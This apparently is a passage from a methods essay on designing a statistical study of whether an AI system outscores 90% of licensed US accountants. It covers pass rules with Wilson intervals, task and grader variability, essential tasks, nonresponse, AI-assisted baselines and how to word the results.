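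If people do each task only once, the theory cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the day, as *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* acknowledges. In a small part of the 1993 study, 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. Differences between pupils that depended on both the task and the date accounted for 59% of the variation, compared with 32% for those that depended on the task alone. If accountants' scores vary in a similar way, spreading their tasks over several days is as important as adding more tasks.

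Similar arithmetic applies to the AI. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses generalizability theory to work out whether an audit of chatbots' brand recommendations needs more repeated runs, more models or both. Suppose the AI's lead over the average accountant has a standard deviation of 1 unit between tasks and 0.5 units between runs of the same task. With one run per task, the standard error of its average lead is 0.18 units. Ten runs reduce it only to 0.16, because there are still only 40 tasks. Three runs would be enough for most tasks, but more are useful where a rare failure would be serious.

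### The rule for passing

The AI beats an accountant if its average is higher than theirs. To pass, it must beat at least 143 of the 150. With 143 wins, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of accountants it outscores runs from 90.7% to 97.7%. With 142, the lower end is 89.8%, so the AI fails.

A system that outscores exactly 90% of workers in the occupation on this test would pass by luck 1.4% of the time. One that outscores 95% would pass 52% of the time, and one that outscores 97% would pass 92% of the time.

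These are shares of accountants' test scores, which depend a lot on luck. With a reliability of 0.585 (the unrounded figure for eight tasks and two graders), an AI that beats 95.3% of the scores is at about the 98.6th percentile of true skill on such tasks. The reliabilities implied by the riflemen's and machinists' results give percentiles of 99.0 and 98.1, so the correction doesn't depend much on which group the accountants resemble. If the rule used corrected scores, 135 wins would be enough.

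The stricter rule is still better, because the Wilson interval doesn't account for chance in which tasks were chosen. An AI with 143 wins has an average lead of 0.85 units, with a standard error of 0.16. A different set of 40 tasks could easily have produced a lead of 0.54 or 1.16, and the AI would then have beaten 86% or 99% of the same accountants. If we allow for the choice of both people and tasks, then correct for luck in the accountants' scores, the lower end of the interval is at about the 90th percentile. The simple rule leaves out both the choice of tasks and the luck in the accountants' scores, and in this example their effects roughly cancel out. They might not in a real study, which should publish both versions.

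Researchers also have to choose human scores carefully, because some statistical methods pull uncertain scores towards the average. This gives a better estimate for each person but makes people look more alike than they are. Gonzalez and Rutkowski simulated 4,000 pupils who each answered eight of 56 questions. The standard deviation was 0.99 for the pupils' true abilities but only 0.87 for the estimates. An AI at the 90th percentile of true ability would therefore appear to be at the 93rd percentile of the estimates. School assessments avoid this by generating several plausible scores for each pupil, which preserves the spread of the group.

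### Essential tasks and the link to the job

Six of the 40 tasks, such as spotting a payment to a fake supplier, are essential. The AI has to reach a minimum score on each of them, however well it does on the others. Standard 5.21, also quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, requires testers to document how they set such cut-offs. Under Standard 5.23, they should also use sound data on how test scores relate to the relevant criteria, where feasible.

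It is better to have a panel of accountants set the minimum scores before the test, based on what would harm a client, than to use the score that 90% of accountants reach. Only 30 people attempt each task, which is too few to estimate that score precisely. If 27 of them reach some score, the true share of accountants who would reach it could be anywhere from 74% to 97%. After the test, the panel should compare its minimums with the human results.

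The AI must reach the minimum in at least nine of its ten runs on each essential task. A system that succeeds on 99% of runs would pass all six tasks about 97% of the time, but only 55% of the time if every run had to succeed. Even ten successful runs rule out only failure rates above 26%.

With matrix sampling, a typical accountant gets one or two of the six essential tasks, so nobody knows how many accountants would pass all six. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the AI faces a stricter standard than accountants do. Paying another 20 accountants to do all six tasks would cost about $60,000, including grading.

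The study also needs some evidence that its scores reflect performance at work. With each accountant's permission, the researchers ask the accountant's supervisor for a new, confidential rating and the employer for records, such as how many of the accountant's reconciliations needed correcting. Suppose 100 accountants have usable ratings with a reliability of 0.61, the figure reported earlier for research ratings. If true skill on the test and true job performance correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation will be only about 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.47.

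That is enough to identify a test unrelated to the job, but not to distinguish a fairly good test from an excellent one. If the correlation is near zero, the researchers should drop the phrase "accountants' work" from their conclusion and describe only the tasks. Even a strong correlation would apply only to people, not to the AI.

### If 60% refuse

Suppose the researchers have to invite 375 eligible accountants to find 150 who agree, and the AI again beats 143 of them. Weighting alone may reverse the result. Suppose half the occupation works at large firms but only 50 of the participants do, and the AI beats 45 of those 50 and 98 of the other 100. Giving each group half the weight cuts the AI's share of wins from 95.3% to 94% and lowers the bottom of the interval to about 89%, so the AI fails with the same 143 wins.

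Even perfect weighting by employer and experience can't correct for unrecorded differences between the accountants who took part and those who refused. The AI could outscore anywhere from 38% of the occupation, if everyone who refused would have beaten it, to 98%, if it would have beaten all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but accountants too busy to take part may well be better than those who could spare 24 hours.

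It is more useful to calculate how much better the refusers would have to be to change the conclusion. Assume that their test scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as the participants' scores. If the AI beats 143 participants and 60% of those invited refuse, the lower end of the interval falls below 90% once the refusers average 0.07 standard deviations higher than the participants. If 20% refuse, the gap needed is 0.18. A narrow pass is therefore fragile at any realistic response rate. But if the AI beats 148 participants, the claim holds for a gap of up to 0.57 standard deviations even when 60% refuse.

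The researchers can also test directly whether refusers score differently from participants. They could offer 30 refusers $1,000 each for a single task, which would cost about $36,000 with grading. Thirty scores would reveal only a large difference, and the people who still refuse might differ from both groups.

### If graders disagree, or favour the AI

In the main design, two graders' scores for the same product correlate at about 0.82. If the correlation were only 0.47, the AI's average would hardly change, because it is based on 800 gradings, but each accountant's average is based on only 16 and would become much noisier. More weak accountants would then score above the AI by luck. A system that would have beaten 143 people in the main design would beat about 141 and fail, although its work would be just as good.

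Random disagreement among graders lowers a strong AI's score, but correcting for reliability can reverse much of this effect. A shared preference for the AI's style is a more serious problem because it consistently raises the AI's score, and it can do so even when the graders agree perfectly. If this preference adds a tenth of a unit, a system that should get 140 wins gets 143.

Researchers could check for this by putting a few dozen products from both the AI and the workers into the same plain style and having new graders mark them.

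### If accountants normally use AI

The main design compares the AI with accountants working without it. If most accountants already use AI every day, that baseline describes a way of working that is disappearing. If their usual AI assistants raise every accountant's score by 0.3 units, the tested AI's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.55 units, and it beats 129 accountants instead of 143. The tested AI may still be above the 90th percentile of unaided accountants, but the study no longer supports the same claim about accountants as they work now.

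It is better to choose one condition for the main test, either with or without the accountants' normal AI tools, according to who will use the result. If the researchers split the sample between the two conditions, each half would have 75 people, and the AI would have to beat 73 of them to pass. With either design, the researchers should record which AI tools each accountant normally uses and how often.

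A baseline for workers who use AI goes out of date quickly. Professional testing standards make test publishers responsible for updating their norms often enough to keep score interpretations accurate. That could mean every few years for a reading test, but perhaps with each major model release for a baseline of accountants who use AI.

### How to word the result

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, asks developers to disclose likely sampling bias and any important differences between the human and AI tests. In this study, one such difference is that each accountant does eight tasks and the AI does all 40.

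If the AI passes in the main version of the design, the researchers could write:

> In March 2027, version 1 of this AI system scored higher than 143 of 150 licensed US accountants (95%) on 40 computer-based accounting tasks. The 95% interval is 90.7% to 97.7%, and its lower end stayed above 90% when we weighted for experience, employer and specialism. It includes uncertainty from the choice of accountants but not from the choice of tasks. We drew the accountants at random from state licensing rolls, and 80% of those eligible took part. They worked alone, with their usual software but without AI, and each did eight of the tasks. The system did every task ten times without human help, and met the minimum on all six essential tasks. The result does not cover meetings, supervision, long-term knowledge of clients, or accountants who are unlicensed or use AI.

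A headline could shorten this to "AI outscores 95% of licensed accountants on computer-based tasks", but "AI is better than 95% of accountants" would overstate the result because it also covers unlicensed accountants and work not done on a computer.

### A cheaper study of a weaker claim

Researchers with about $100,000 could test whether the AI is better than the median licensed accountant. They would draw 50 accountants from the same rolls and give each of them four tasks from a set of 20, so that ten people attempt each task. The AI would do each task five times. One grader would mark each of the 300 completed tasks, and a second would mark a fifth of them. At $100 an hour, the accountants' 600 hours and the graders' 360 hours would cost $96,000.

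With only four tasks, each accountant's score is very unreliable (reliability is about 0.39). This harms a claim about the median much less than a claim about a high percentile, because luck moves a very good AI's percentile towards the middle but doesn't move an AI that is exactly at the 50th percentile. Halving the hours per person may also make it easier to recruit busy accountants.

If a system beat 32 of the 50 people, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be just above 50%. But with only 20 tasks, the choice of tasks affects the result more than the choice of people, and allowing for both raises the number of wins needed to about 40. A system good enough to get 143 wins in the larger study would be expected to beat about 46 of the 50 here.

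If it did, the researchers could write that the system "performed better than the median licensed US accountant working without AI on computer-based accounting tasks". They should also report the number of wins and the response rate. They should not call 46 wins out of 50 the 92nd percentile, because the interval around that result extends down to 81% even before allowing for the choice of tasks.
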